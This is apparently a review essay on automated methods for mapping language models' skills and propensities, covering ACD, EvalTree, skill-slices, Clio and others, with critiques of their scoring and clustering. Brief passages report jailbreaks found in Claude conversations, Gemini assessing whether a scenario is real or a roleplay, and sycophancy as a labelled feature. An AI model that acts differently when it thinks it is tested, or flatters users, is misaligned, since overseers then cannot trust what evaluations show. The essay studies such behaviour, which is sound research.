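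They call this quite high. But the F1 formula leaves out the 4.5% in the bottom right corner, the wrong answers that the scoring caught. Since GPT-4o was usually right, a judge that said "correct" every time, without looking at the answers, would have an F1 of about 0.88. It would agree with the raters on the 78.6% of answers that they accepted and be wrong about the other 21.5% (the figures add up to slightly over 100% because of rounding). Overall, it would agree with the raters slightly more often than the real scoring did.

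Raters called 21.5% of the answers wrong, and the scoring caught about a fifth of those (4.5% of all answers). When the scoring marked an answer as a failure, raters agreed only 41% of the time, which is still better than the roughly 21% expected from a judge that failed answers at random.

If these proportions held for all 1,330 families, the map would contain about 145 failures. Raters would agree with 60 of those and call the other 85 correct, and they would find about 225 more failures among the successes. The list of failures is therefore mostly wrong, and it misses most of the failures raters would identify. The list of successes is mostly right, as expected when most answers are right. Someone using ACD to look for weaknesses before releasing a model would need to recheck every failure by hand, along with a sample of the successes.

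The appendix confirms that the judge marked some correct answers as failures. GPT-4o correctly solved a quadratic equation in one case and found the right volume for a cone with its top cut off in another.

Failures that the judge missed could also distort the comparison between groups of tasks. The four groups with the lowest success rates are advanced mathematics, puzzles, spatial tasks and data interpretation, where many questions have definite answers. The four groups with perfect scores all involve open-ended writing. GPT-4o may well be better at recipes than at algebra, but the same pattern would appear if it were equally good at both and the judge rarely failed an answer that read well. The automatic report did not allow for missed failures, and said that GPT-4o showed "a surprising depth of understanding in legal principles" on the legal tasks.

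The raters made mistakes too. They were paid 25 cents per task and had up to two minutes for each, but their average hourly pay implies that they took just under a minute. If they misjudged 10% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones, regardless of the automatic verdict, then about 14% of the answers were actually wrong, and the scoring caught 30% of those. If they misjudged 15% of each, the scoring caught 44% of the wrong answers. And if they wrongly rejected 19% of the good answers that the scoring accepted, all of its apparent misses could be rater errors.

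This makes the figure of one fifth quite uncertain. The finding about false alarms is more certain, because with 10% or 15% rater error, slightly under 40% of the reported failures would be real. Allowing for the raters' mistakes doesn't necessarily make the judge look better, since a hurried person and a language model might both accept the same polished wrong answer, and then there were more failures than either noticed. Lu and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's success rate fell steeply on harder tasks when the raters scored it, but hardly changed when it was scored automatically. Either the raters became too strict on hard tasks or the judge became too lenient.

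### What t-SNE does to the groups

Even with perfect scoring, the 25 groups might not be real, because ACD finds them in a flattened picture and not in the embeddings themselves. To draw this picture, t-SNE first decides how much each task counts as a neighbour of each other task. If task *i* has the embedding $x_i$, the weight of task *j* as its neighbour is

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp\left(-\lVert x_i - x_k\rVert^2 / 2\sigma_i^2\right)}$$

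The weight shrinks quickly with distance, at a rate that depends on $\sigma_i$. The program adjusts $\sigma_i$ separately for each task so that every task has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity, which ACD sets to 50. The program then puts a point on the page for each task and moves the points until the neighbour weights on the page match the original ones as closely as it can. It penalizes separating close neighbours much more heavily than putting unrelated tasks near each other.

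The result usually shows well which tasks are close together, but almost nothing else about it is reliable. Large gaps between groups may mean nothing. Crowded and sparse regions look similar because every task gets about fifty neighbours, however far away they are. 15 of ACD's 25 groups have fewer than fifty members, so the positions of their points depend partly on tasks outside the group.

*t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) gives an example in which all the points are nearly the same distance from one another, yet t-SNE draws two clear clusters. In another, the data split easily into two groups, apart from one badly placed point, and t-SNE draws a shapeless blob. The paper also proves that t-SNE can't show a point as extremely far from all the rest. This matters for ACD because it is meant to find "unknown unknowns". A task quite unlike any other might be the most interesting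 in the archive, and t-SNE would place it near the others.

HDBSCAN then looks for regions of the picture "that are denser than the surrounding space" (*ClusTop*, 2023). The density of points can be pictured as the height of a landscape under water. As the water level falls, islands appear, grow and merge. HDBSCAN keeps the islands that last over a wide range of water levels and contain enough points, at least 16 in ACD. Unlike K-means, it doesn't need the number of groups in advance, and it can leave points out as noise. But the groups it finds depend on the density of points in the picture, which t-SNE has altered.

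HDBSCAN can label a large share of the data as noise. *Trilingual Topic Modeling of Sri Lankan Parliamentary Debates* (2026) reduced the dimensionality of 288 speeches with a method similar to t-SNE and then applied HDBSCAN, which left out 41.7% of them. The groups formed from the rest were purer than those from other methods.

ACD, however, seems to put every task in a group. In each of the three runs that Lu and colleagues describe, the group sizes add up to the total number of tasks. The largest group in each run also has a vague name, such as "Creative interdisciplinary design and analysis across multiple domains". These groups may well be leftover tasks, which GPT-4o named as it would any other group. If so, the 185 tasks in the largest "capability" that ACD found in GPT-4o were grouped together only because they didn't fit anywhere else.

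Another problem is that the text ACD embeds includes a line recording whether the subject succeeded, along with the task's name, description and capability. Two recipe tasks might therefore end up slightly further apart because GPT-4o passed one and failed the other, and groups with very high or low success rates would become more likely. The effect may be small, since this is one line among several, but the line would be easy to remove. Researchers could also cluster the original embeddings, or redraw the picture with several perplexities and keep only the groups that appear every time.

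Even then, these would only be groups of similar texts, like those produced by clustering existing test questions. The naming prompt also encourages topical labels by instructing GPT-4o to use specific words from the tasks, such as "poem", and to avoid general terms such as "problem-solving".

### A different inventor, a different map

Lu and colleagues ran ACD with three pairs of models, for 5,000 rounds each:

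| Scientist | Subject | New task families | Groups | Lowest success rate in any group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 1,330 | 25 | Advanced mathematics, 54.8% |
| GPT-4o | Llama3-8B | 1,395 | 27 | Puzzles, 28.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | GPT-4o | 2,873 | 46 | Quantum cryptography, 75.0% |

The first and last rows describe the same model, but their maps differ greatly. Nine of the 46 groups in Claude's map, holding 22% of its tasks, have "quantum" in their names, including quantum-inspired music and quantum-inspired storytelling. GPT-4o's map of itself has no such groups, but it does have groups for recipes, humour and legal texts, which Claude's map lacks. The most obvious feature of the first map, a weakness in advanced mathematics, doesn't appear in Claude's map because Claude's tasks did not form a group for ordinary mathematics.

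Claude's tasks formed more groups partly because there were more of them, and the minimum group size was fixed at 16. Claude had more tasks because 57% of its proposals passed the novelty filter, compared with 27% of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o did the filtering in both cases, so the higher pass rate could mean that Claude was more inventive, or only that its ideas were unlike those GPT-4o usually produces.

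Lu and colleagues, however, report that ACD gives consistent results. They ran it three times with different random seeds, for 500 rounds each, and the tasks from all three runs covered roughly the same areas of a t-SNE plot. They conclude that ACD can produce a stable "capability signature" for a given model. But GPT-4o was both scientist and subject in all three runs, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the signature describes the scientist or the subject.

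The choice of categories seems to depend mostly on which model is the scientist. In the other runs, the groups stayed broadly similar (code, puzzles, poetry, recipes and so on) when Llama3-8B replaced GPT-4o as the subject and the scientist stayed the same. They changed a great deal when a different scientist tested the same subject.

The scores within the categories do depend on the model being tested. Lu and colleagues gave Llama3-8B the same 1,330 task families that GPT-4o had written for itself. Llama3-8B did worse almost everywhere, and the gap was wider in work with several steps of reasoning than in creative writing. Using the same tasks makes this comparison fairer than one between separate runs, although a lenient judge would also narrow the gap in creative writing. The fresh run on Llama3-8B also found clearer failures than GPT-4o's run did, such as a puzzle in which Llama3-8B repeated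 the same deductions until it ran out of space.

Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientist models for broader coverage. That should find more failures, but it would not settle which scientist's categories to use. They also say ACD should add to existing tests, not replace them, which seems right. ACD finds things worth checking with little effort, and its 25 groups are a convenient way to sort them.

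### Successors with stricter scoring

The closest successor, *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025), avoids the grading problem by testing its system, ACE, on mathematics, where questions have definite answers. The scientist, OpenAI's o4-mini, divided mathematics into ten areas and 78 capabilities, then wrote and solved 8,529 tasks. It checked each solution in a separate pass and threw out those that seemed wrong. The tested model's answer scores 1 if it matches the solution and 0 otherwise.

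The researchers worked through 180 tasks by hand to test this check. It accepted 158 of the 172 correct solutions and rejected seven of the eight incorrect ones. As with ACD, a checker that accepted everything would have been right more often, 95.6% of the time against 91.7%. But this check is far more useful than ACD's scoring because it catches most of the errors. Rejecting a good task wastes a few cents, whereas accepting a wrong solution would mark a subject wrong for answering correctly. The main uncertainty is the small sample of eight errors. Afkanpour and colleagues also found that many tasks under the same capability were too alike, so a high score might reflect one trick.

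In ACE, the scientist model writes the categories before the subject model is tested, rather than discovering them by clustering. The result is much like a hand-built taxonomy, except that a language model wrote it. As evidence that the 78 capabilities have a sensible structure, Afkanpour and colleagues show that capabilities in the same area have similar embeddings. However, the embedded text includes the area's name, so this similarity is partly built in. They also note that t-SNE separates the areas more clearly than a simpler method does, but this is to be expected because t-SNE can exaggerate clusters.

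ACE also tries to predict scores on capabilities it hasn't tested. It places all 78 capabilities on a t-SNE plot and assumes that neighbours have similar scores. A statistical model called a Gaussian process estimates each missing score from the tested capabilities nearby, and the estimate is more uncertain the further away they are. ACE then tests whichever capability would be most informative. One rule picks the capability with the most uncertain score, and another picks the one whose test would most reduce the average uncertainty.

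Afkanpour and colleagues tried this on OpenAI's o3-mini, using half the capabilities to predict the other half. The prediction errors fell at a similar rate under both rules, but the second rule reduced uncertainty faster. Only the errors show whether the map is right. With its settings fixed, a Gaussian process calculates uncertainty from the positions of the tested points, not their scores, so the uncertainty would fall just as quickly if the scores were random. Still, predicting held-out capabilities is a good test, provided the method beats a guess that o3-mini does equally well at everything. The method also assumes that o3-mini performs similarly on capabilities with similar wording, which the work of Wu and colleagues described earlier gives reason to doubt.

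The models tested in ACE, which include o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are newer than those in ACD but also no longer current. A stronger scientist model could write harder tasks and check them better. It would presumably still write more tasks on some topics than on others, so the comparison between scientist models would be worth repeating.

Invented tasks can also be used for training. Zhou, Yang and colleagues, in *Proposer-Agent-Evaluator (PAE)*, had one model propose tasks for a program that operates websites, and another judge from the program's actions whether it had succeeded. They used these judgments as rewards to train the program. Its success rate rose by about 50% in relative terms, including on websites and tasks it had not practised on. Because the improvement carried over to new cases, this is stronger evidence than anything in ACD that invented tasks can exercise general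 abilities. The result doesn't show which abilities improved, since the program was trained on all the tasks together.

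## Can skills be read off the questions in existing tests?

Most benchmark questions come with a known answer, which avoids the worst problem with tasks that a model invents, but few are labelled with the skills they require. Since 2024, several groups of researchers have used a language model to add those labels, then grouped other models' results by skill. They tested models from 2023 and 2024, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so we can infer little about current models from the strengths and weaknesses they found. But the methods are still in use, and in October 2026 researchers were comparing new ones with EvalTree, from March 2025.

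### Where the labels come from

Moayeri and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only one skill in each step of its worked solutions and to name that skill at several levels of detail. It might label one step in a question about sheet music "perception", "visual recognition", "symbol identification" and "treble clef recognition". All the questions that share a label form a *skill-slice*, and a model's accuracy on the slice is its score for that skill. A question goes into a slice for every usable label it has, so one wrong answer can lower a model's score on many skills.

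Writing out a solution does bring up more skills. In a sample of 1,195 items, GPT-4o named about ten skills per item this way, but only about six when asked simply to list them. (For 4% of items it ignored the request for a list and answered the question.)

The 46,000 items came from 12 benchmarks, 11 of which combine pictures with text. GPT-4o produced 128,000 different labels, but only 278 of them appeared on at least 100 items. Merging near-duplicates, such as "trigonometry" and "trigonometric calculation", raised the number of usable slices to 332. Pooling the benchmarks gave 51% more slices than keeping them separate.

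The labels seem good. People accepted 95.7% of a sample, about the same share as the LLM judges did. The labels were about as good on questions that GPT-4o had answered wrongly, which makes sense because one can tell that a question requires reading musical notes even if one misreads them. For example, the solution that Moayeri and colleagues gave GPT-4o to imitate wrongly states that the scale of F sharp major contains the note A, and so picks the wrong answer, but the skills it names are sensible.

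However, a model may do badly on a slice because it lacks another skill that the same questions require. If most questions about percentages also involve reading a chart, a model that misreads charts will appear bad at percentages. To test skills separately, Moayeri and colleagues turned single steps of the solutions into short questions, such as "What are the notes?", and asked each one five times. They counted how often a model contradicted itself, since at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. Models contradicted themselves more on skills where their slice accuracy was low, with a correlation of −0.675.

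This is useful support, with two reservations. The researchers chose the 20 skills with the lowest accuracy, the 20 with the highest and 20 from the middle. Including so many extremes makes a correlation look stronger than it would across all skills. Also, a model that gives the same wrong answer five times passes the test.

EvalTree has GPT-4o mini read each question with its correct solution and write one phrase to label the whole question. QualEval, an earlier method that Zeng and colleagues rebuilt from its description, starts with a list of capabilities for the whole test. A language model reads the questions in batches of 20 and lists the capabilities they need, then condenses the combined list until 20 remain. It rates how relevant each capability is to each question, and an optimization program assigns every question to exactly two capabilities, regardless of how many it needs.

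All these labels describe questions, so they can't show which part of an answer went wrong. *CRAFT* (2026) instead labels the criteria in a grading rubric and clusters each criterion separately. A legal question might have one criterion for finding the right statute and another for applying an exception to it. A cluster can then contain failures to apply an exception from questions about quite different laws.

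*SkillVerse* (Tian, Sun and colleagues, 2025) goes further and labels the models' answers. Gemini 1.5 Pro compares two models' answers and writes a critique, which a program splits into separate verdicts on whether a model succeeded, partly succeeded or failed at a particular task. The method then clusters the task descriptions and calculates the share of favourable verdicts in each cluster. Because the critiques depend on what each model wrote, each model family gets a slightly different set of clusters. The Llama 3, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3 families had 54, 58 and 55 clusters, which the researchers then had to match up.

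People who compared pairs of these tasks mostly agreed with the clustering. Excluding pairs they rated as in between, it put together 92% of the pairs they found similar and separated 88% of those they found different. But the scores depend on the critic. When GPT-4o repeated Gemini's job on 1,000 pairs of answers, their judgements correlated at only 0.65. Tian and colleagues reduce the problem by using ordinary programs to check instructions such as word limits, which language models judge unreliably.

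### Searching for weaknesses

EvalTree builds a tree from its phrases with the repeated K-means described earlier, using the silhouette score to choose how many groups, from two to ten, to create at each branch. If no split of a group has a positive score, it leaves that group undivided. GPT-4o mini then names the groups from the bottom up.

On MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the tree showed that GPT-4o mini got 75.1% of questions right when they involved counting combinations and arrangements, but only 49.1% when they involved analysing geometric figures with trigonometry. To turn a tree like this into a list of weaknesses, the user sets a threshold, and the program does the following:

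1. It asks of each group how often a model whose true accuracy equalled the threshold would score this low or lower. If the answer is less than 5%, the group counts as weak. With a threshold of 40% and 25 items, a model with five right answers is weak (2.9%), but one with six isn't (7.4%).
2. It works down from the top of the tree and reports a weak group only if every subgroup with at least 20 items is also weak. If a model does badly at algebra overall but well at basic operations, the real weakness probably lies further down.
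3. When it reports a group, it doesn't look below it, so the reported weaknesses never overlap.

The 5% applies to each test separately, and building a tree from thousands of items involves many tests. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that they don't correct for this, and say that users can account for it when they choose a threshold.

How well that works depends on the size of the groups. Llama 3.1 8B got 48.7% of the MATH test questions right. Suppose its true accuracy were 48.7% on every kind of question, so it had no particular weaknesses, and the threshold were 40%. The program would then wrongly flag a group of 25 questions only 0.3% of the time. But it would flag a group of six whenever the model got all six wrong, which would happen 1.8% of the time. If the program tested 200 groups of six, we would expect three or four false weaknesses. A lower threshold or a larger minimum group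 size would prevent most of these.

The number of weaknesses reported also depends on the threshold, so *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks* (2025) counted them at several thresholds when it repeated the MATH analysis on five other models. This is sensible because a weakness that appears at only one threshold deserves less trust.

*Language Models can Categorize System Inputs for Performance Analysis* (Sobhani, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that guards against chance more carefully. A language model reads batches of questions, often ones that the tested model failed, and proposes categories directly, without clustering. The method then discards any category too vague for a model to classify questions confidently. Finally, it finds the questions that match each remaining category and keeps the categories where the tested model's performance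 is unusually high or low. In one trial, 128 proposed categories shrank to 67 after the check for vagueness and to 7 at the end.

They applied this to people's choices between answers from Llama 3-70B and Claude 3 Opus. They used 30% of the data to find categories and the other 70% to test them, and they tightened the significance threshold from 5% to 1% because they were testing five categories. Only one passed. When the request was to make a text more professional, people preferred Llama's answer 35.4% of the time, compared with 52.5% overall. The differences in the other four categories, which included jokes and psychological insight, might be due to chance.

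Their comparison of coding models shows why this care is necessary. They highlight that CodeLlama-70B beat GPT-4o on network operations (39.0% to 37.3%) and web scraping (41.7% to 39.6%), despite scoring 11 points lower overall. These percentages match 23 versus 22 correct answers out of 59, and 20 versus 19 out of 48. If those are the actual counts, CodeLlama-70B led by only one question on each task.

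### Weak models and hard questions

A low score may also reflect hard questions rather than a weak model, and this problem is harder to fix. GPT-4o scored 23 points below its average on network operations, which is unlikely to be chance. But DeepSeek-Coder-33B also scored 23 points below its average, and CodeLlama scored 11 below. All three models may be bad at network programming, or those questions may be long, ambiguous or strictly marked.

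EvalTree compares a model with a fixed threshold, so it reports both kinds of group as weaknesses. For the same reason, Chen and colleagues criticize diagnoses that look only at a model's failures. Their method tries to separate weaknesses specific to one model from questions that are hard for every model. Someone improving a single model may want to know about every low score, but someone choosing between models needs to know where they differ.

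The same ambiguity affects one of the main results on skill-slices. Moayeri and colleagues split each slice into text-only items from MMLU-Pro and items with pictures. For each of three models, accuracies on the two parts had a correlation of at least 0.79 across all the slices. They take this as evidence that the slices reflect something deeper than the form of the question.

It probably does show that slices which are hard in text are also hard with pictures. It doesn't show that each model has its own stable strengths, as these invented scores for two models illustrate:

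| Slice | Model X, text | Model X, pictures | Model Y, text | Model Y, pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 92% | 83% | 88% | 87% |
| Unit conversion | 58% | 57% | 62% | 53% |
| Rotating shapes | 30% | 25% | 30% | 25% |

The correlation between text and picture scores is 0.99 for both models, because arithmetic is easy and rotating shapes is hard. But X is better than Y at arithmetic in text and worse with pictures, and the reverse is true for unit conversion. Anyone who used the text scores to choose a model for picture questions would choose the wrong one. To test for model-specific skills, one could subtract the models' average on each slice from each model's score, then correlate the remaining text and picture scores. In this table, that correlation is −1.

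The routing experiment is better evidence, because routing helps only if the models differ in predictable ways. For each question, Moayeri and colleagues used all the other questions to score GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the skills that question tests, giving more weight to rarer skills. They then sent the question to the model with the highest score. This raised accuracy by up to 3.2 percentage points compared with using one model for every question.

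Some of that gain doesn't require skills. When their results for each benchmark are weighted by its number of questions, routing by skill scores about 71.0% and the best single model about 68.1%. Using the best model for each benchmark would have scored about 69.6%, enough for about half of the improvement, though that figure is slightly generous because the best models are chosen with hindsight. Skill labels therefore seem to add about 1.4 points beyond knowing which benchmark a question came from.

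The gain was larger on MMLU-Pro, where routing scored 62.9% and the best single model 59.5%. Moayeri and colleagues emphasize this result because most of the questions used to measure the skills came from benchmarks with pictures. But the slices that matter for a law question may well be mostly other MMLU-Pro law questions. Gemini was strong in science and weak in law, so routing by MMLU-Pro's own 14 subjects might do nearly as well, and this would be easy to test.

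Even a predictable difference between models may come from a habit rather than a skill. All three models had instructions to be concise and to answer multiple-choice questions with only the letter. A model that worked through the calculation anyway would look better at computing molar mass, one of Gemini's apparent strengths. Repeating the tests with instructions to reason step by step would show whether Gemini keeps its lead.

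Tian and colleagues tried something more ambitious, which was to predict failures on tasks nobody had tested. They gave GPT-4o a report of Gemini 1.5 Flash's strengths and weaknesses and asked it to think of new tasks that Gemini would find difficult. People then wrote 150 prompts for each of the selected tasks. Gemini succeeded 55% of the time, 22 points less than on tasks that GPT-4o had proposed without seeing any results. It managed only 27.1% when told to avoid certain sounds, for example, and 14.8% when logical rules determined which words it could use. (The paper's abstract describes the 55% as the success rate of the predictions, but it is Gemini's success rate on the tasks, so lower is better.)

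Writing without the sound "th" is probably hard for most models, however, so GPT-4o may have learned from the report only that strict constraints are difficult, rather than anything specific to Gemini. A second experiment avoids this problem by comparing models of different sizes from the same family, such as Claude 3 Opus and the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. This time GPT-4o had to propose tasks on which the larger model would do worse. The larger models led by an average of 10.6 points on tasks proposed without the skill report, but by only 0.5 points on tasks proposed with it.

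The predicted reversal did not happen on average, but the larger models' advantage almost disappeared. Since both models got the same prompts, difficulty alone can't explain this, unless the tasks were so easy or so hard that both models scored about the same. I think this is some of the best evidence here that a skill map can be informative about tasks outside its data, though it rests on only ten tasks.

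New questions can also mislead if there is nothing to compare them with. Sobhani and colleagues found four categories of school mathematics that Claude 1.2 struggled with, and had Claude 3 Opus write 370 more questions for them. Claude 3 Haiku, which scored 90.1% on the original benchmark, scored 59.8% in the category of ages and dates. But all four Claude models they tested dropped by at least 10 points in all four categories. That pattern would also appear if the new questions were harder than the originals or if the answer key had some errors. Writing new questions in the same way for categories where the models did *well* would have shown how much of the drop came from the questions.

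### Finding weaknesses on purpose

Zeng and colleagues devised three tests for comparing methods that list a model's weaknesses, and applied them to EvalTree, QualEval and TextDiff. TextDiff gives GPT-4o 50 questions that a model failed and 50 that it solved, and GPT-4o suggests 20 weaknesses.

The first test checks whether the weaknesses persist on new questions. The researchers found weaknesses using 4,000 questions from MATH, then had GPT-4o mini decide which of another 1,000 questions required each weak skill. The tested models did worse on questions requiring the weak skills EvalTree found than on those requiring the weak skills other methods found. The same was true for a collection of real chatbot requests, where the researchers measured how often a judge preferred one model's answer to another's.

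Some of the weaknesses that rival methods reported were in areas where the model did no worse than average. TextDiff suggested that Llama 3.1 8B struggled with matrices and determinants, but the model got 60% of those test questions right, compared with its average of 48.7%. QualEval listed "logical reasoning and problem-solving strategies" as a weakness, but Llama scored 48.9% there, about the same as its average.

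The comparison slightly favours whichever method can produce the most lists. For each minimum list length, Zeng and colleagues took the lowest accuracy that any threshold gave on the test questions, so a method with more distinct lists had more chances to score low by luck. However, the weaknesses EvalTree found carried over to questions from other sources. When the researchers placed questions from CollegeMath, another benchmark, into the tree built from MATH, models generally did worse in the weak branches than in the strong ones. Chance therefore probably doesn't explain most of these weaknesses, but the branches could still be hard for every model.

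The second test starts from weaknesses that the researchers planted. They wrote ten phrases describing mathematical skills, and GPT-4o mini decided which questions needed each one. They then invented a set of results for an imaginary model. If a question needs *m* of the ten skills, the chance of a right answer is

$$P(\text{right}) = p \times d^{\,m}$$

With *p* = 0.7 and *d* = 0.2, the imaginary model gets 70% of ordinary questions right, 14% of those that need one planted skill and 2.8% of those that need two. The methods see only the results and have to work out what the weaknesses are. Here is how they did with ten guesses each:

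| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EvalTree | 0.71 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| TextDiff | 0.48 | 0.95 | 0.64 |
| QualEval | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.52 |

Precision is the average share of a guess's questions that involve a planted weakness. Recall is the average share of a planted weakness's questions that the guesses cover. QualEval's categories are so broad that they cover almost everything, including thousands of questions where the imaginary model has no weakness. EvalTree's categories are narrower. For example, one planted weakness concerned Vieta's formulas, which relate a polynomial's coefficients to its roots. EvalTree identified those formulas, while the other two methods identified only trouble with polynomials or equations.

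This is a good test because the right answer is known in advance, but it is an easy one for methods of this kind. Every planted weakness is a phrase in ordinary language about what a question requires, and the methods all search for such phrases. GPT-4o mini also writes EvalTree's labels and decides which questions have the planted weaknesses and which match the guesses. Real weaknesses may not correspond to phrases of this kind. A model might lose track after six steps of working, or make mistakes with large numbers, whatever the question is about. Those failures would be spread thinly over the whole tree, so no branch would stand out.

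The imaginary model is also simpler than a real one, because every question without a planted weakness is equally easy for it. On a real benchmark, the method would have to find weaknesses among questions that vary widely in difficulty. A harder test would be to weaken a real model in a known way, for instance by leaving one topic or type of calculation out of its training, and see whether the method could identify what was missing.

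### Training on the weaknesses

The third test is an intervention, in which Zeng and colleagues used a model's weaknesses to decide what to teach it. GPT-4o mini wrote 128 new practice questions on its weak skills, with answers, and the researchers trained the model on them. They repeated this five times with different random seeds. Llama 3.1 8B improved from 48.7% to 52.4% on MATH, two and a half times the gain from practice questions on mathematics in general. DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B improved from 29.2% to 36.9% on DS-1000, a test of programming for data science. Practice aimed at the weaknesses that TextDiff or QualEval found helped less.

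Such large gains from so little training suggest that the lists are useful. It is less clear whether the categories are skills, because these scores cover the whole test. Training a model on each of EvalTree's nine MATH weaknesses in turn, and measuring its accuracy on the other eight before and after, would show whether the weaknesses are separate.

The improvement may also have come from harder practice questions. GPT-4o mini wrote each practice question after seeing five examples from the weak category, which by definition contains questions the model tends to get wrong. Its questions may therefore have been harder than those it wrote for mathematics in general, and harder practice may teach more. A fair comparison would use examples from across the benchmark that the model gets wrong just as often.

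One result in the appendix supports this doubt. Zeng and colleagues also built the tree with a different clustering procedure that always splits a group in two. After training guided by that tree, Llama scored 52.9% on MATH, compared with 52.4% for the original tree. If a differently built tree gives the same benefit, the benefit doesn't show that the original branches are the right ones. On DS-1000, however, the original tree did better, 36.9% to 33.4%, so how the questions are grouped can matter.

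*CRAFT* compares its groups of rubric criteria with EvalTree's groups of questions by training on the data chosen with each, using the same process for both. This is a practical way to find out which grouping is better for choosing training data. As evidence about skills, it has the same limitation unless one also checks which abilities improved.

### A weakness produced by voters

EvalTree's most instructive finding was an apparent weakness that turned out not to be real. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare two models' answers to the same prompt and vote for the better one. Zeng and colleagues grouped 44,230 of its prompts into a tree, ranked 64 models within each group, and looked for groups where strong models ranked surprisingly low.

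In one group, GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 ranked well below Zephyr-7B and Alpaca 13B, two much weaker models. GPT-4o mini had named the group "Facilitating inclusive, ethical, and strategic communication and engagement across diverse and sensitive contexts". Taken at face value, the map showed that GPT-4 was bad at discussing sensitive subjects.

When the researchers read the prompts, they found many toxic requests. An automatic filter flagged 19.5% of the prompts in this group, compared with 4.7% across the whole collection, and it probably missed others. GPT-4 and Claude tended to refuse such requests, and voters tended to prefer models that complied. When the filter flagged only one of the two answers as toxic, voters in this group chose the toxic answer 86.8% of the time, and they either chose it or voted for a tie 97.4% of the time. Across all of Chatbot Arena, the figures were 50.9% and 72.0%.

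The percentages for this group match 33 and 37 votes out of 38, so the sample may be small, but the preference for toxic answers would still be clear. The low ranking was a real pattern in the data and would probably have recurred with new prompts and new voters. It arose because GPT-4 tended to refuse and voters disliked refusals, neither of which is apparent from the group's name.

It's less clear whether this explains the whole ranking, since the filter did not flag four fifths of the prompts in the group. Removing the toxic prompts and ranking the models again would show how much GPT-4's rank improves. The same check would be useful for the preferences between Llama 3 and Claude 3 Opus that Sobhani and colleagues analysed, because a model can lose votes on jokes by refusing to tell some of them.

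## Can the same methods find behaviours that are not skills?

GPT-4 probably ranked low on sensitive subjects in large part because it tends to refuse toxic requests, a tendency that a map of skills cannot record. Some researchers look for such tendencies, called propensities, directly. They group transcripts of conversations between people and a model by what happens in them, and each group represents a propensity. The procedure is much the same as for test questions, but transcripts have no answer key, so there are no scores to check the groups against.

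### From conversations to categories

Many of these methods follow the pattern of *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024), a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its model Claude without having staff read their chats. A language model first summarizes one aspect of each conversation, such as the task the user wants done, and leaves out private details. Clio then embeds and clusters the summaries and names the groups, much as EvalTree does with its phrases, and arranges the groups in a tree. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

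In a sample of a million conversations, web and mobile app development made up just over 10%. Clio also found patterns that no single conversation would reveal, including a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines.

To test Clio, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial chats from a known list of topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. This shows that Clio can recover topics when they exist. Sorting real chats is probably harder, because a model wrote each artificial chat to fit one category, while a real chat may change topic partway through.

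Clio's main categories describe what users ask for. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) used the same tools to study how Claude responds. The researchers took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, 91% of them with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 in which the reply required judgement rather than mainly facts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then listed the values the AI showed in each conversation. A value here means any consideration about what is good or right that appears to influence a reply. If a user complains about a badly matched job and the AI suggests proposing a new role to the employer, the label might be "personal agency".

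This produced 3,307 different values, which K-means sorted into 266 groups, then 26, then 5 (practical, epistemic, social, protective and personal). The researchers edited the names by hand. The most common values were helpfulness, in 23.4% of conversations, and professionalism, in 22.9%. Some rare values, such as "dominance" and "amorality", led the researchers to possible jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards.

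A 2026 project with Google's Gemini cast a wider net. Its method, LLM-driven feature discovery, works as follows:

1. Split each transcript into the user's turns, the model's thoughts (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its responses.
2. Ask a language model to list 10 to 20 notable features of each piece, such as "backtracks in reasoning" or "uses emojis". It sees only one piece at a time.
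3. Embed and cluster the features, separately for users, thoughts and responses, and have a language model name each cluster from 100 random features.
4. Look for correlations, by testing whether the features of the user's turns predict those of the thoughts and responses.

The researchers ran this method on 100,000 chats and found about 20,000 features. The more interesting ones included Gemini tracking how much text it could still write, assessing whether a scenario was real or a roleplay, and getting stuck in endless loops. A developer would want to know about the loops, but few people would have thought to list them in advance.

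### What the labels count

The percentages in such a map are better understood as how often another copy of Claude singled out a behaviour than as how often the behaviour occurred. Huang and colleagues' figure for helpfulness is 23.4%, but Claude was presumably trying to help in far more of the conversations they studied.

Small changes in the instructions can change these figures considerably. When Huang and colleagues asked the labelling model for the values that users had stated, it found at least one in 45.1% of conversations. When they asked how Claude had responded to the user's values, it found values to respond to in 64.3%, probably because this question was not limited to values the user had stated outright.

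Human reviewers agreed that the extracted values fitted the conversation 98.8% of the time. That rules out widespread use of invented values, but a reviewer can easily accept "helpfulness" as a description of a helpful reply. The check doesn't show whether a second reader, given only the conversation, would have chosen the same few labels out of thousands. Huang and colleagues also acknowledge that Claude may be inclined to find helpful behaviour because its training emphasized it.

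In the Gemini project, the labelling model was told to look for features that were novel or surprising and as different from one another as possible. This suits a search for oddities, but ordinary behaviour will go unmentioned. The prompt also included examples, such as "sycophantic response" and "the model is depressed", which may have influenced what the labelling model found despite an instruction not to anchor on them.

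Patchy labelling may also help explain why the search for correlations mostly failed. The researchers trained a simple statistical predictor for each of the 1,000 most common clusters of thoughts and of responses, and measured its accuracy with the F1 score. The most predictable response feature was HTTP status codes (0.89), which tended to appear when the user had mentioned programming interfaces. Portuguese was second (0.85), which Gemini wrote when the user did. Only five thought clusters scored above 0.52.

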